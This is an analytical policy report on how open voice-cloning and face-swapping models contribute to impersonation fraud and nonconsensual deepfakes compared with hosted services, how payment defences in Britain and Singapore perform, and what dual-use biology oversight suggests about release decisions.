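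Cloning clearly creates some new victims, but the evidence is mainly individual cases. The Arup employee relied on a video meeting with several familiar colleagues to check a suspicious message, which would have been a reasonable check before synthetic video. The effect on families is less clear because scammers posed as grandchildren in trouble long before cloning, though a cloned voice may fool relatives who would have noticed a stranger's. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that older adults suffered $352 million of the AI-linked losses recorded by the FBI, but that figure includes investment schemes and does not show who would have been safe without AI.

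Cloned voices might also fool the software that recognises customers by voice. Losses from telephone banking in Britain fell by 53 per cent in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest figure UK Finance has recorded, but they should have risen if clones were defeating this software on a large scale. Part of the fall is due to customers using telephone banking less, and UK Finance also says that voice recognition software still works well as a defence.

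Experiments most strongly support the claim that cloned voices and faces can lower the cost of fraud, though fraudsters are not known to have exploited this widely. Cloning has also claimed victims who would not otherwise have been defrauded, but nobody has counted them. It plausibly makes fraud more likely to succeed as well, especially in calls from a supposed relative, but nobody has yet measured this properly.

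### Why there is no credible estimate of the added losses

The losses that would not have occurred without cloning can be written as

added losses = T × s × a

where T is the total lost to impersonation fraud, s is the share of that money lost in frauds that used a cloned voice or face, and a is the share of those losses that the fraudsters could not have caused by other means. Reported figures give a minimum for T, but s and a are unknown.

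The answer depends almost entirely on the guesses. With the FTC's $3.5 billion as T, if clones were involved in 1 per cent of the losses and half of those would have happened anyway, cloning added $17.5 million. If clones were involved in 20 per cent and only a tenth of those would have happened anyway, it added $630 million. The official data rule out neither figure, so a published range would mostly reflect its author's assumptions. The FBI's $5 million for cloned relatives is neither a maximum nor a minimum, because it leaves out victims who did not complain or did not suspect a clone, and some of the callers it counts may have been human.

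The share *s* would be easier to measure than *a*. Police or banks could take a random sample of recorded impersonation frauds and have forensic examiners test each recording. If they found clones in 5 per cent of 1,000 recordings, the sampling margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, and any mistakes the examiners made on phone-quality sound would add to the uncertainty. Recorded calls may also differ from unrecorded ones, because banks record their own lines and few families record theirs. Estimating *a* would require the kind of controlled comparison that nobody has yet run, and evidence from fraudsters about what they would have done without the clone.

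## What open models add beyond hosted services

Even if cloned voices and faces cause large losses, open models may add little to them. Without open voice cloners and face-swapping models, some fraudsters would have used a commercial service, some would have bought illicit software, and others would have gone on impersonating people without AI. Open models add only the losses that fraudsters would not have caused by these other means.

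### Commercial services with weak checks

A commercial cloning service is the most obvious substitute for an open voice cloner. In 2025 Consumer Reports examined products from six companies. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* states that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box to confirm that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers easily got round this. Descript did best, because it made users record a specific statement of consent, which is difficult to fake without a clone from another service. Claburn reported in The Register that Descript and three of the others opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address.

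Anyone stopped by the check on Resemble AI's hosted service could download Chatterbox, the company's open voice cloner, and run it without a check, but the testers did not need to do this.

Some of these companies may have improved since then, but in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), law students from UCLA allege that Speechify still asks only for an email address and a ticked box, and has no working filter for fraudulent text. In their tests, the service read out the words of several known scams, including a grandchild's plea for bail money and a manager's request for gift cards. It also repeated the fake Biden message from the New Hampshire primary in a clone of Biden's voice. The complaint comes from an advocacy group, but a regulator could easily repeat the tests. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked Speechify and three other companies about their precautions,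 according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026).

Hosted cloning is also cheap. Speechify's lowest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, though the complaint says the company charges $228 for a full year at once. At the conversion rate given in the complaint, that plan includes about two hours of speech, and a $49 plan includes eight. If the allowance renews every month, a two-minute message on the larger plan costs about 20 cents. At that price, a fraudster who takes $2,000 from each victim would cover the cost of the messages if one in 10,000 succeeded. An open model makes each message almost free, but that saves little unless the fraudster sends an enormous number of messages.

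### Face-swapping software for scam centres

Open models matter more in the best-documented case of live video, Haotian AI, a Chinese-language program that replaces a caller's face with someone else's during a video call. WIRED's *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams* (2025) reports that its makers have marketed it to people who run online fraud in Southeast Asia. Victims of romance and investment scams often ask for a video call, and the program lets the fraudster appear as the person in the profile photographs. Officials at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime have identified more than ten face-swapping tools that criminals in the region may be using.

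In 2026, a reporter from the technology news site 404 Media bought a copy of a Chinese real-time deepfake program used in scams. 404 Media's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* concludes that the program is "likely based on open source face swap tools". Tom Cross of the security company GetReal examined the program's files and found inswapper, a face-swapping model that anyone can download. Inswapper's developer, InsightFace, told 404 Media that it had published the model for research only and could not control what anonymous people did with it. InsightFace does vet the companies that license its technology commercially.

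Haotian's customers pay mainly for convenience. The reporter paid $1,998 for a year's use and $498 for a custom face. A technician installed the program remotely, and the face was ready the same day the reporter sent the photographs. Yet a free program that ran inswapper had already topped GitHub's list of trending projects in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*. Buyers were paying about $2,500 for help with something they could have assembled for free, which suggests that many fraudsters lack the skill or patience to use an open model directly.

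The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis found that Haotian had received more than $4 million since October 2023. If every customer had paid what the reporter paid, the total would cover about 1,600 annual licences with one face each. That is few for an industry that employs hundreds of thousands of people, though several workers could share a licence and the tracing may have missed some payments.

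Without open models, Haotian, which emerged around 2021, might have used its income to license a model under a false pretext or pay someone to train one. A Vietnamese anti-fraud group told 404 Media that scam centres use free open-source programs, software they develop themselves and tools from outside contractors. Without inswapper, Haotian would probably have needed more time and money, and might have charged more. Fraudsters could also work without face-swapping. Some scam centres build imitation police offices with flags and put their workers in uniform, which is enough to impersonate an official whom the victim has never seen, but not a colleague of the victim.

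A detector for inswapper's output might not have caught Haotian's, because Haotian refines each face after swapping it, so the victim sees a different picture from the one the open model produces. Charles Fross, an author of a 2025 study, told 404 Media that a detector called Xception was about 89 per cent accurate on control samples but classified almost all of Haotian's output as genuine. Zoom, whose meeting software Haotian works with, announced a built-in detector for the summer of 2026. That detector could help whatever model the fraudster uses, if it recognises the final image.

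### What other evidence shows about tools

Investigators have also found hosted models inside software for scam centres. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS with the Associated Press, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. The tools' source code showed that their makers had built in leading models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One product translated conversations into more than 100 languages and offered a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that could help a worker pose as an expert. Another helped managers monitor the workers.

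These tools handled text, so they don't show which voice cloners fraudsters prefer. But a provider's ability to monitor accounts evidently did not deter their makers from using hosted models. The known cases of cloned media are also mixed, since the fake Biden recording came from a commercial service and Haotian relies on an open model.

Fraudsters' discussions offer little evidence that AI has changed how they carry out most frauds. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides posts on the underground forum Dread into six stages of fraud. It found only eight references to AI among more than 1,000 events in the two stages that cover carrying out a fraud and extracting the money. Discussion of AI was concentrated in an earlier stage, in which people acquire capabilities. Forum posts are an imperfect guide, because criminals do not describe everything they do and scam centres can train staff in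 private.

Police often have no way to identify the tool. Washington's Metropolitan Police Department warned the public in November 2025 about people impersonating its officials on video calls. The department told 404 Media that it had received no reports of scammers using deepfakes, even though Haotian's staff had sent the reporter a demonstration picture of a call with the department's logo. Even a victim who realises the face was fake is unlikely to know which program produced it.

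### How the options compare

A fraudster's main options differ more in cost, required skill and risk of exposure than in output quality. The table uses Speechify as the example of a hosted service.

| Option | Price | What the user has to do | Who could notice the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted voice cloner | $19 a month, charged yearly | Open an account and upload a sample | The provider |
| Open voice cloner | Free, apart from the computer | Install and run the software | Nobody |
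| Haotian AI | $1,998 a year, plus $498 per face | Supply photographs and a powerful computer | A seller that markets to scammers |
| Human impersonator | Wages, or the cost of forced labour | Find someone with the right language and manner | Other members of the group |

Open and hosted voice cloners are now close in quality. ZONOS3-Mini, the open model that runs on a phone, slightly outscored the better of two commercial services on its developer's own benchmark. Zyphra trained the larger ZONOS2 on more than six million hours of audio, up from about 200,000 for its predecessor. It reports that transcription software transcribes ZONOS2's speech about as accurately as that of leading open and proprietary models. A developer's own tests are weak evidence that its model is better, but they make it unlikely that fraudsters would lose much quality by switching between hosted and open models.

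Open models are not clearly slower than hosted services, since some, such as ZONOS2, also generate speech in real time. But a fraudster can use a downloaded model to build an automated caller that no provider can shut down. A human impersonator can also respond immediately, but can't make hundreds of calls at once as an automated caller can.

The clearest thing an open model adds is freedom from a provider's supervision, which matters more to a fraudster when providers supervise well. A fraudster gains little by avoiding a service that has only its customers' email addresses and rarely checks what they generate. An open model would be much more attractive if services verified identities and consent and closed abusive accounts quickly.

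### A formula for the added loss

The contribution of open models can be written as

added loss = A × o × (1 − r)

where A is the loss due to cloning, o is the share of that loss caused with open tools, and r is the share of the open-tool losses that would have happened anyway because the fraudsters would have moved to another tool. A leaves out frauds that would have succeeded without cloning, so r should count only moves to other cloning tools. Otherwise the calculation would subtract the work of human impersonators twice.

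Suppose that total losses (A) are $100 million and that open tools were involved in 60% of them (o = 0.6), or $60 million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. If 90% of that $60 million would have been lost anyway (r = 0.9), open models added $6 million. If r is 0.5, they added $30 million. Identifying the tool used in every case would establish o, but the estimate would still vary fivefold depending on which of these values of r is assumed.

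The value of r also differs between fraudsters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that developers specify whom they are worried about before they test a model, including the person's technical skill, money, organisation and time. The paper is about weapons and cyberattacks, but its advice also suits fraud. Someone with no technical skill who wants one cloned voice can use a hosted service, so r is probably high. A group that wants to change faces live, without a provider watching, has fewer substitutes that don't depend on open models, so r may be lower.

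Hosted services' safeguards also affect r. Consumer Reports found weak checks at hosted services, so most people who use an open voice cloner for fraud could probably have used a hosted one. Stricter checks would lower r, making open models responsible for more of the loss even if the models themselves did not change.

The same dependence limits what stricter checks can achieve. In the example, fraudsters caused $40 million of losses with tools that were not open. If those tools were all hosted services, and 90 per cent of the losses would have moved to open models under tighter checks, tightening the checks alone would have prevented $4 million. With r at 0.9, withholding every open model while hosted checks stayed weak would have prevented $6 million. Doing both might have prevented far more than the combined $10 million, because fraudsters would have had neither easy alternative.

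### One more release or all of them

The formula gives very different results for a single release and for all open models together. Suppose ten equally good open voice cloners each account for $6 million of the $60 million. If one developer had withheld its model, the model's users would have moved to the other nine, so r is 1 for that model and its release added nothing. But if all ten developers had withheld their models and r were 0.5, they would have prevented $30 million of the $60 million.

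Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release an eleventh open voice cloner needs the first, because nobody can recall the ten already released, while a legislator deciding whether to allow such models before any are released would need the second.

The added harm from a clearly better model needs a separate estimate. Suppose criminals use the model instead of older tools in frauds worth $10 million, and the older tools would have succeeded in only 80 per cent of them by value. The release then adds $2 million in fraud losses. Detectability affects this figure only if a detector was stopping some frauds before the release.

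### A better-documented harm

Researchers know much more about open models' role in nonconsensual sexual images. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai, a site where people share modified image models, for models labelled as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439, downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects included people with small followings on Instagram. In a closer study of about 2,000 models of identifiable people, 96 per cent of the subjects were women. Many models' descriptions suggested sexual use, but the researchers did not generate any images, and download counts do not show how many images people made.

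The researchers also found possible evidence that one release led to more celebrity models. Uploads of these models rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its open image model Flux. Of the Flux variants they examined, 29 per cent depicted real people, compared with 7 per cent of the variants of Stable Diffusion, which had been available for two years. If Flux had merely replaced Stable Diffusion, total uploads of celebrity models should not have jumped. The timing does not prove that Flux caused the rise, but Flux was better than earlier open models and cheaper to adapt, which would explain it.

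*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, the developer, had filtered sexual images out of the second generation's training data.

| Version | Sexual material in the training data | Search results for sexual images on Civitai | Modified models tagged as sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Included | At least 179,345 | 37,075 |
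| 2.x | Filtered out | 128 | 186 |
| XL | No details published | At least 300,000 | 19,015 |

The filtered version was evidently of little use for making sexual images, although Kamachee and colleagues caution that other changes to the model may have contributed. The comparison does not show that filtering reduced the total number of images, because people could keep using version 1.x, and users complained online that version 2.x was unsuitable. In the formula's terms, version 2.x had a very small share of the harm, but the older model was an almost perfect substitute.

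After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users organised to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face. People who think restraint is futile could cite this, but Kamachee and colleagues reply that extra effort still deters casual offenders, many of whom are teenagers. They compare this with online piracy. One study found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined people could still find the copies.

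Closed models can cause the same harm. In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing feature of xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of up to 7,751 an hour. By contrast, Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used OpenAI's DALL-E 2, an earlier hosted model with several layers of filtering, this way at scale. Keeping the weights private gives a company ways to prevent abuse, but doesn't ensure that the company uses them.

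### What carries over to fraud

Some of this also applies to fraud that uses synthetic voices and faces. A few popular models can account for a large share of the abuse, so one developer's choices can matter. Intermediaries turn open models into products for people without technical skill, as Haotian's makers did. A hosted service with weak safeguards is a ready substitute for an open model, whether the user wants a sexual image or a cloned voice.

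The estimates for sexual deepfakes do not apply to voice fraud. Researchers can count sexual deepfake models because people train a separate variant for each subject, name it after her and post it publicly. Current voice-cloning models copy a new speaker from a few seconds of audio without retraining, so a fraudster has no modified model to post and researchers have nothing comparable to count.

Hosted services are also better substitutes for open models in fraud than in making sexual images of real people. Most companies that sell image generators try to block such images, which sends determined users to open models. Voice-cloning companies, however, sell the capability a fraudster wants, and a message asking a relative for help may look ordinary. This suggests that r is higher for cloned voices than for sexual images, at least while consent checks remain weak.

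Removing sexual images from the training data seems to have worked for Stable Diffusion 2.x, and an image generator is still useful without them. Developers can't prevent fraudulent calls the same way, because the calls consist of ordinary speech and there is no separate body of material to remove. The closest equivalent is to withhold the ability to copy new voices, but that would also withhold it from people who are losing their own.

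Offenders also differ in how easily technical work deters them. A teenager may give up on making a sexual deepfake if it takes an afternoon of such work. The same obstacle is unlikely to deter a scam centre that pays $2,500 for someone to install a false face, though it might deter an individual fraudster with no budget.

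## Defences that do not depend on spotting the fake

A fraudster with a perfect voice clone still needs the victim to believe the request, approve a payment and send it to an account the fraudster controls. A defence at any of these steps can work without anyone judging whether the voice was real. If such defences were good enough, it would hardly matter whether detectors recognised a new voice cloner's output.

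### How each defence works

The simplest defence is to hang up and call the person on a number you already have. A fraudster can imitate a son's voice, but a call to the son's own number should reach the son. Fraudsters therefore give reasons not to check, such as a lost phone or a need for secrecy. Checking also fails if the fraudster controls the channel, as when a reply to a hijacked WhatsApp account goes to the fraudster. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) counts 391 cases in six months in which fraudsters approached the contacts of hijacked WhatsApp accounts.

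Companies can require two people to approve a large payment. If a deepfake of the chief executive fooled one employee in ten, it would fool two employees who checked independently only once in 100 attempts. It would succeed almost as often as before if the second employee trusted the first instead of checking. At Arup, a second approver who had joined the same fake meeting would have added little protection.

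With a payee-name check, the bank compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. This exposes a fraudster who poses as a supplier but gives a stranger's account number. It is less effective against a fraudster who poses as a grandson, says the money should go to his lawyer, and gives the account holder's real name.

A payment delay gives the victim time to calm down and call someone. It should work best against a fake emergency, which depends on haste. It is weaker against romance fraud, in which British victims made an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, according to UK Finance.

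Caller authentication makes it harder for callers to display somebody else's phone number. Under the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs the call to show how sure it is that the caller may use the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. Large phone companies had to adopt it on the internet-based parts of their networks by mid-2021. The signature is lost if the call crosses older equipment, and a fraudster calling from a legitimately obtained number can pass the check. American imposter-scam losses rose in 2025, but they might have risen faster without the system, so the rise doesn't show that it failed.

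Singapore's major retail banks have introduced a notice that appears in the bank's app whenever the bank calls a customer. If a caller claims to be from the bank and no notice appears, the customer has good reason to hang up. But the notice only protects against people posing as the bank.

Cameras and recorders can also digitally sign media as they record it, but this would stop fraud only if targets refused to act on unsigned material. A company could set that rule for its own video meetings, but not for ordinary phone calls, which carry no file to sign.

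### Payee checks and refunds in Britain

Britain's largest banking groups introduced payee-name checks from 2020, covering about 90 per cent of transactions on the two main payment systems, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The checks are most relevant to invoice fraud, in which a fraudster redirects a genuine payment to another account. UK Finance's figures show that invoice fraud losses fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, while the number of cases halved. No comparable figures exist for the years before 2020, so losses before and after the checks began can't be cleanly compared.

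The checks did not prevent a surge in other frauds. Total losses from payments that victims authorised rose by 39 per cent in 2021. Cases in which the fraudster posed as the police or a bank reached 29,406 that year, then fell to 6,016 by 2025. Most of that fall had happened by 2023, so the refund rules that followed cannot have caused it. The average loss per case rose from about £4,700 to £9,200. The decline in cases may have ended, as Lloyds (2026) reports that its cases of this type rose by 18 per cent year on year in the second quarter of 2026.

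Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule applies whether or not the fraudster used a cloned voice. The sender's and recipient's firms each pay half. They can refuse if the customer was very careless, unless a vulnerability made the customer less able to protect themselves.

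The rule gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money, and the bank can do this without hearing the call. In its evaluation for the regulator, Frontier Economics compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
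| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

Frontier Economics estimated that losses fell by 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, after adjusting for the time of year. UK Finance reports that losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025. The two figures are compatible because UK Finance dates a fraud by when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it. Because of this delay, the evaluation cannot yet show what happened to frauds that victims report late.

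The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it worked comes from differences between firms. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23 per cent at most. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, which may account for part of the difference. But interviews with firms also suggest that the rule had an effect. One firm that had not belonged to the voluntary refund scheme called the new rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls.

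Some of the fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that entire increase, its estimated net effect would range from a loss of £4 million a year to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule.

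### Singapore's narrower rules

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024. As the telecoms regulator IMDA explained when proposing it, the framework covers phishing, in which a fraudster obtains the victim's login details and takes the money without permission. The bank is first in line to pay if it neglected its duties, and the phone company is second if it neglected its own. If both met their duties, the victim receives no compensation under the framework.

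Someone who sends money to a scammer posing as their daughter therefore falls outside it. Victims also made the transfer themselves in 80.8 per cent of the scams that Singapore's police recorded in the first half of 2026.

Banks must also block a suspicious transfer of more than S$25,000, or hold it for 24 hours, if it is part of a rapid draining of the account. An account is being rapidly drained if more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within a day, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims*. The rule would not cover a S$5,000 transfer made in response to a fake emergency.

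Scam cases in Singapore fell by 27.6 per cent in 2025, the framework's first year, and losses fell by 17.9 per cent to S$913.1 million (The Online Citizen, *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease*, 2026). But cases of scammers impersonating government officials more than doubled to over 3,000, with average losses above S$72,000 (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). Police figures for 2026 are also mixed.

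| Losses | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | S$30.0m | S$9.6m |
| Impersonation of government officials | S$132.9m | S$90.8m |
| Calls from a fake friend | S$3.0m | S$0.8m |
| Business email compromise | S$19.5m | S$57.3m |
| All scams | S$500.2m | S$410.6m |

The framework's designers would have hoped for the fall in phishing, but the fall in fake-friend calls, from 1,052 cases to 353, must have other causes, because those victims usually send the money themselves. By mid-2026 more than 1.3 million phone subscribers had chosen to block calls from abroad. The government had also limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards and introduced caning for scam offences. Meanwhile, impersonation on social media and messaging services rose from 397 cases to 587, so some fraudsters may have switched from phone calls to these channels.

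Payment controls also raise false alarms. Gan (2026), chairman of the central bank, told parliament in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that a substantial number of the payments banks flag are legitimate. The bank no longer tries to recognise a fake voice, but it must still identify customers who have been deceived, and they log in and approve payments as any other customer would. It has more evidence to go on, such as the customer's habits and the history of the receiving account, and better voice cloning does not change that evidence.

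### When the voice is the password

Voice authentication is an exception, because the voice is the safeguard. A bank's software compares a caller's voice with a stored sample, and a good clone is designed to pass that comparison. A bank that relies on voice authentication needs either a detector that works on phone calls or another way to identify customers.

Britain's low losses from telephone banking fraud suggest that banks have coped with the attacks they have faced so far. But few fraudsters may have tried good voice clones, so the low losses don't show that the software would withstand a large number of them.

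A secret that the customer never speaks is safer. In July 2026 Singapore added passkeys to Singpass, its national login service. The user's phone holds a private key that never leaves it, and the service checks a response that only that key can produce. A bank could similarly ask callers to confirm their identity in its app. Customers without smartphones would need another option, and they may be the ones who depend most on telephone banking.

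### Who remains exposed

A refund rule now gives British families some protection if a fake relative persuades them to make a domestic bank transfer, but it does not cover cash, money sent abroad or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Only 24 per cent of consumers surveyed in January 2025 knew about the rule, and only half of victims sought a refund. Refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 per cent between firms, although differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap.

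Santander UK (2026) reported £160,000 stolen in the first half of the year through "Hi Dad" scams, in which fraudsters pose as a relative. That was less than 1 per cent of the £36 million that its customers lost to all scams. Calling the real relative back would stop many of these frauds, but nobody can require a frightened parent to do so.

Small firms are worse placed than large ones because the owner may be the only person who can approve a payment. The British rule covers microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, but a firm with 30 employees gets no guaranteed refund. UK Finance's members returned 46 per cent of business losses in 2025, compared with 64 per cent of personal losses. When fraudsters posed as a chief executive, victims lost an average of £28,000 per case and recovered only 20 per cent of their losses.

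Victims in many other countries have even less protection. American federal law, for example, generally does not require banks to refund transfers that the customer authorised. A developer who publishes a voice cloner cannot limit it to countries with refund rules, which is why Tse and colleagues include a society's resilience in their release decisions.

### Who pays

British payment firms spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million more each year on fraud controls, claims and compliance because of the new rules. Their total refund bill did not change, because refunding a larger share of losses offset the fall in fraud. The effect varied widely between firms, and one firm's annual refund costs rose by the equivalent of 2.6 per cent of its revenue. Customers also face delayed payments and extra questions, and probably higher charges.

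Banks and consumer groups want technology companies to contribute. Two-thirds of British cases of authorised payment fraud began online, though these accounted for only about a third of the losses. Which? (2026), a consumer group, accuses technology companies such as Meta of letting fraudsters operate on their platforms "while consumers pay for their complacency". Computer Weekly quotes a complaint that technology companies will have little influence in anti-fraud partnerships until they help to fund them. The PSR, the British payments regulator, plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. These demands apply to the companies that carry the fraud to the victim, but not to the developers of voice cloners.

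Banks would need most of these defences anyway, which is the best reply to the complaint about shifting the burden. A callback exposes a human impersonator as well as a clone, and a payee check works the same way against both. Suppose a country spends £50 million a year on such controls and AI plays an essential part in 4 per cent of the fraud they address. Dividing the cost in proportion would attribute £2 million a year to AI, and only part of that to open models.

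That calculation leaves out burdens that cloning itself creates, such as having to replace banks' voice checks and teach families to distrust familiar voices. Developers impose these burdens on people who never use their models. They can fairly argue that they should not pay for old weaknesses in the payment system, but that argument is much weaker when a new release makes a working safeguard useless.

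### Defences take years, models take months

Singapore began reviewing how to share phishing losses in July 2021, and its framework took effect almost three and a half years later. British payee checks started at the largest banks in 2020, and the latest expansion came in October 2024. By comparison, ten months separated Alibaba's open speech models from Zyphra's voice cloner, which is small enough to run on a phone.

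These defences can take a long time to set up, but they do not need updating for every model, so the delay matters mainly the first time. A detector may need retraining after each new release, whereas calling a known number works as well against next year's voice clone as against this year's. Six months' warning from a developer can give banks time to retrain a detector or switch off a voice check, but it is too short to build a national refund scheme. Where such a scheme already exists, the next undetectable voice cloner adds less risk than the first one did.

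## What dual-use biology oversight shows

Biologists have argued for more than twenty years about research that could make a threat harder to detect. Much of this research is dual-use, meaning that it has good aims but someone could use its results to do harm. American lists of experiments that need special scrutiny have long included work that would help a pathogen escape detection. These lists are the closest precedent for making detectability a condition of releasing a generative model.

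### Detection on the list of concerns

In 2004 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after the committee's chairman, Gerald Fink. The report lists seven classes of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone does them, or at least before anyone publishes them in full. The sixth covers work that "would enable the evasion of diagnostic/detection modalities". Others cover work that would defeat a vaccine or help a disease spread.

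The Fink committee wanted early review because scientists discuss their results long before they submit a paper. Local biosafety committees would look at each proposal first and pass difficult cases to a national committee. The Fink committee left publication decisions to scientists and journals. It thought vague government limits on publication would discourage research on defences, and that this was a greater danger than accidentally publishing something harmful.

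The government adopted a similar list in March 2012. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), a project needed special oversight if it met three conditions:

- It involved one of 15 named pathogens or toxins.
- Researchers could expect it to have one of seven effects, which included anything that "facilitates their ability to evade detection methodologies".
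- Somebody could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

Evading detection was therefore never enough by itself to trigger a risk assessment. When a project met all three conditions, the funding agency weighed its risks and benefits and agreed on a plan with the researchers. They could change the experiment, add security, check whether existing treatments would work against what it produced, or decide when and how widely to report the findings. If the risk was still too high, the agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their paper, or it could classify the work or refuse to fund it.

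If a voice-cloning model went through the same process, its developer might have to make the watermark more durable, warn banks before release, or remove the model's ability to copy new voices. The developer would have to abandon the release only if none of these measures was enough.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-known dispute over dual-use research began a few months before that policy existed. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Both papers described modified viruses that could spread between mammals.

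The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel created in 2004, reviewed the papers. It could advise but had no legal power over publication. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that government officials asked for the review, while *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the journals' editors did. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. This would tell health officials that the virus could become a pandemic threat without showing readers how to create one.

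In January 2012 the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in such research, and the pause lasted a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization produced a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. The American government then asked the board to consider revised versions of both papers. At the end of March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarification.

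The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers no longer appeared to give anyone the immediate means to cause harm. The details might help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and withholding them could damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on. The six dissenters thought people could still misuse Fouchier's paper directly and that surveillance was too weak to benefit from it soon.

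Leaving out the details also posed a practical problem. It made sense only if the health officials who needed them could still get them, and nobody had a secure way to send them only to selected readers. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that members "couldn’t make redaction work" because no good international mechanism existed and no agency would take on the job. The board's majority and minority both called for such a mechanism.

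CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported on 20 April that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had accepted the board's advice, while the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting the revised paper. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

A hosted service partly solves the problem the board could not solve, because it lets selected people use a model without receiving a copy. A developer that sends the weights to outside researchers still has that problem.

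An open voice cloner would also do badly on the majority's main test, because a person who downloads one can misuse it the same day. A reader of the H5N1 papers would still have needed a laboratory, materials and skill to misuse them. But the board was willing to restrict information only if the potential harm was also very serious, and a single fraud is far less serious than a pandemic.

### The rules since 2012

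In 2013 the US health department set stricter conditions for funding H5N1 research of this kind. The first, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the modified virus could arise in nature. If it might arise anyway, studying it could help people prepare, but if not, the research would create a danger that would otherwise be very unlikely to exist.

The same reasoning can help a developer decide whether publishing a voice cloner would assist defenders. If other groups are about to release similar models, publication gives detector makers an early look at a threat they will soon face anyway, but it creates that threat if nobody else can build a comparable model.

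In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. Agencies could exempt urgent work. One group of scientists wanted such research curtailed until its risks and benefits had been credibly measured. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that its results were too unpredictable for accurate risk-benefit analysis. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework under which officials above the funding agency reviewed the riskiest proposals.

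The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the earlier rules into two tiers. The lower tier included work likely to make a pathogen or toxin harder to detect with "standard diagnostic or analytical methods". Before such work could begin, the funding agency had to approve a plan to reduce the risk and decide that the benefits justified the remaining risk. The upper tier covered potential pandemic pathogens and required a review by the agency's parent department, which had to find that no safer method would be equally effective. A project could fall into the upper tier if it made a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread between people, but not merely because it made one harder to detect.

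The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

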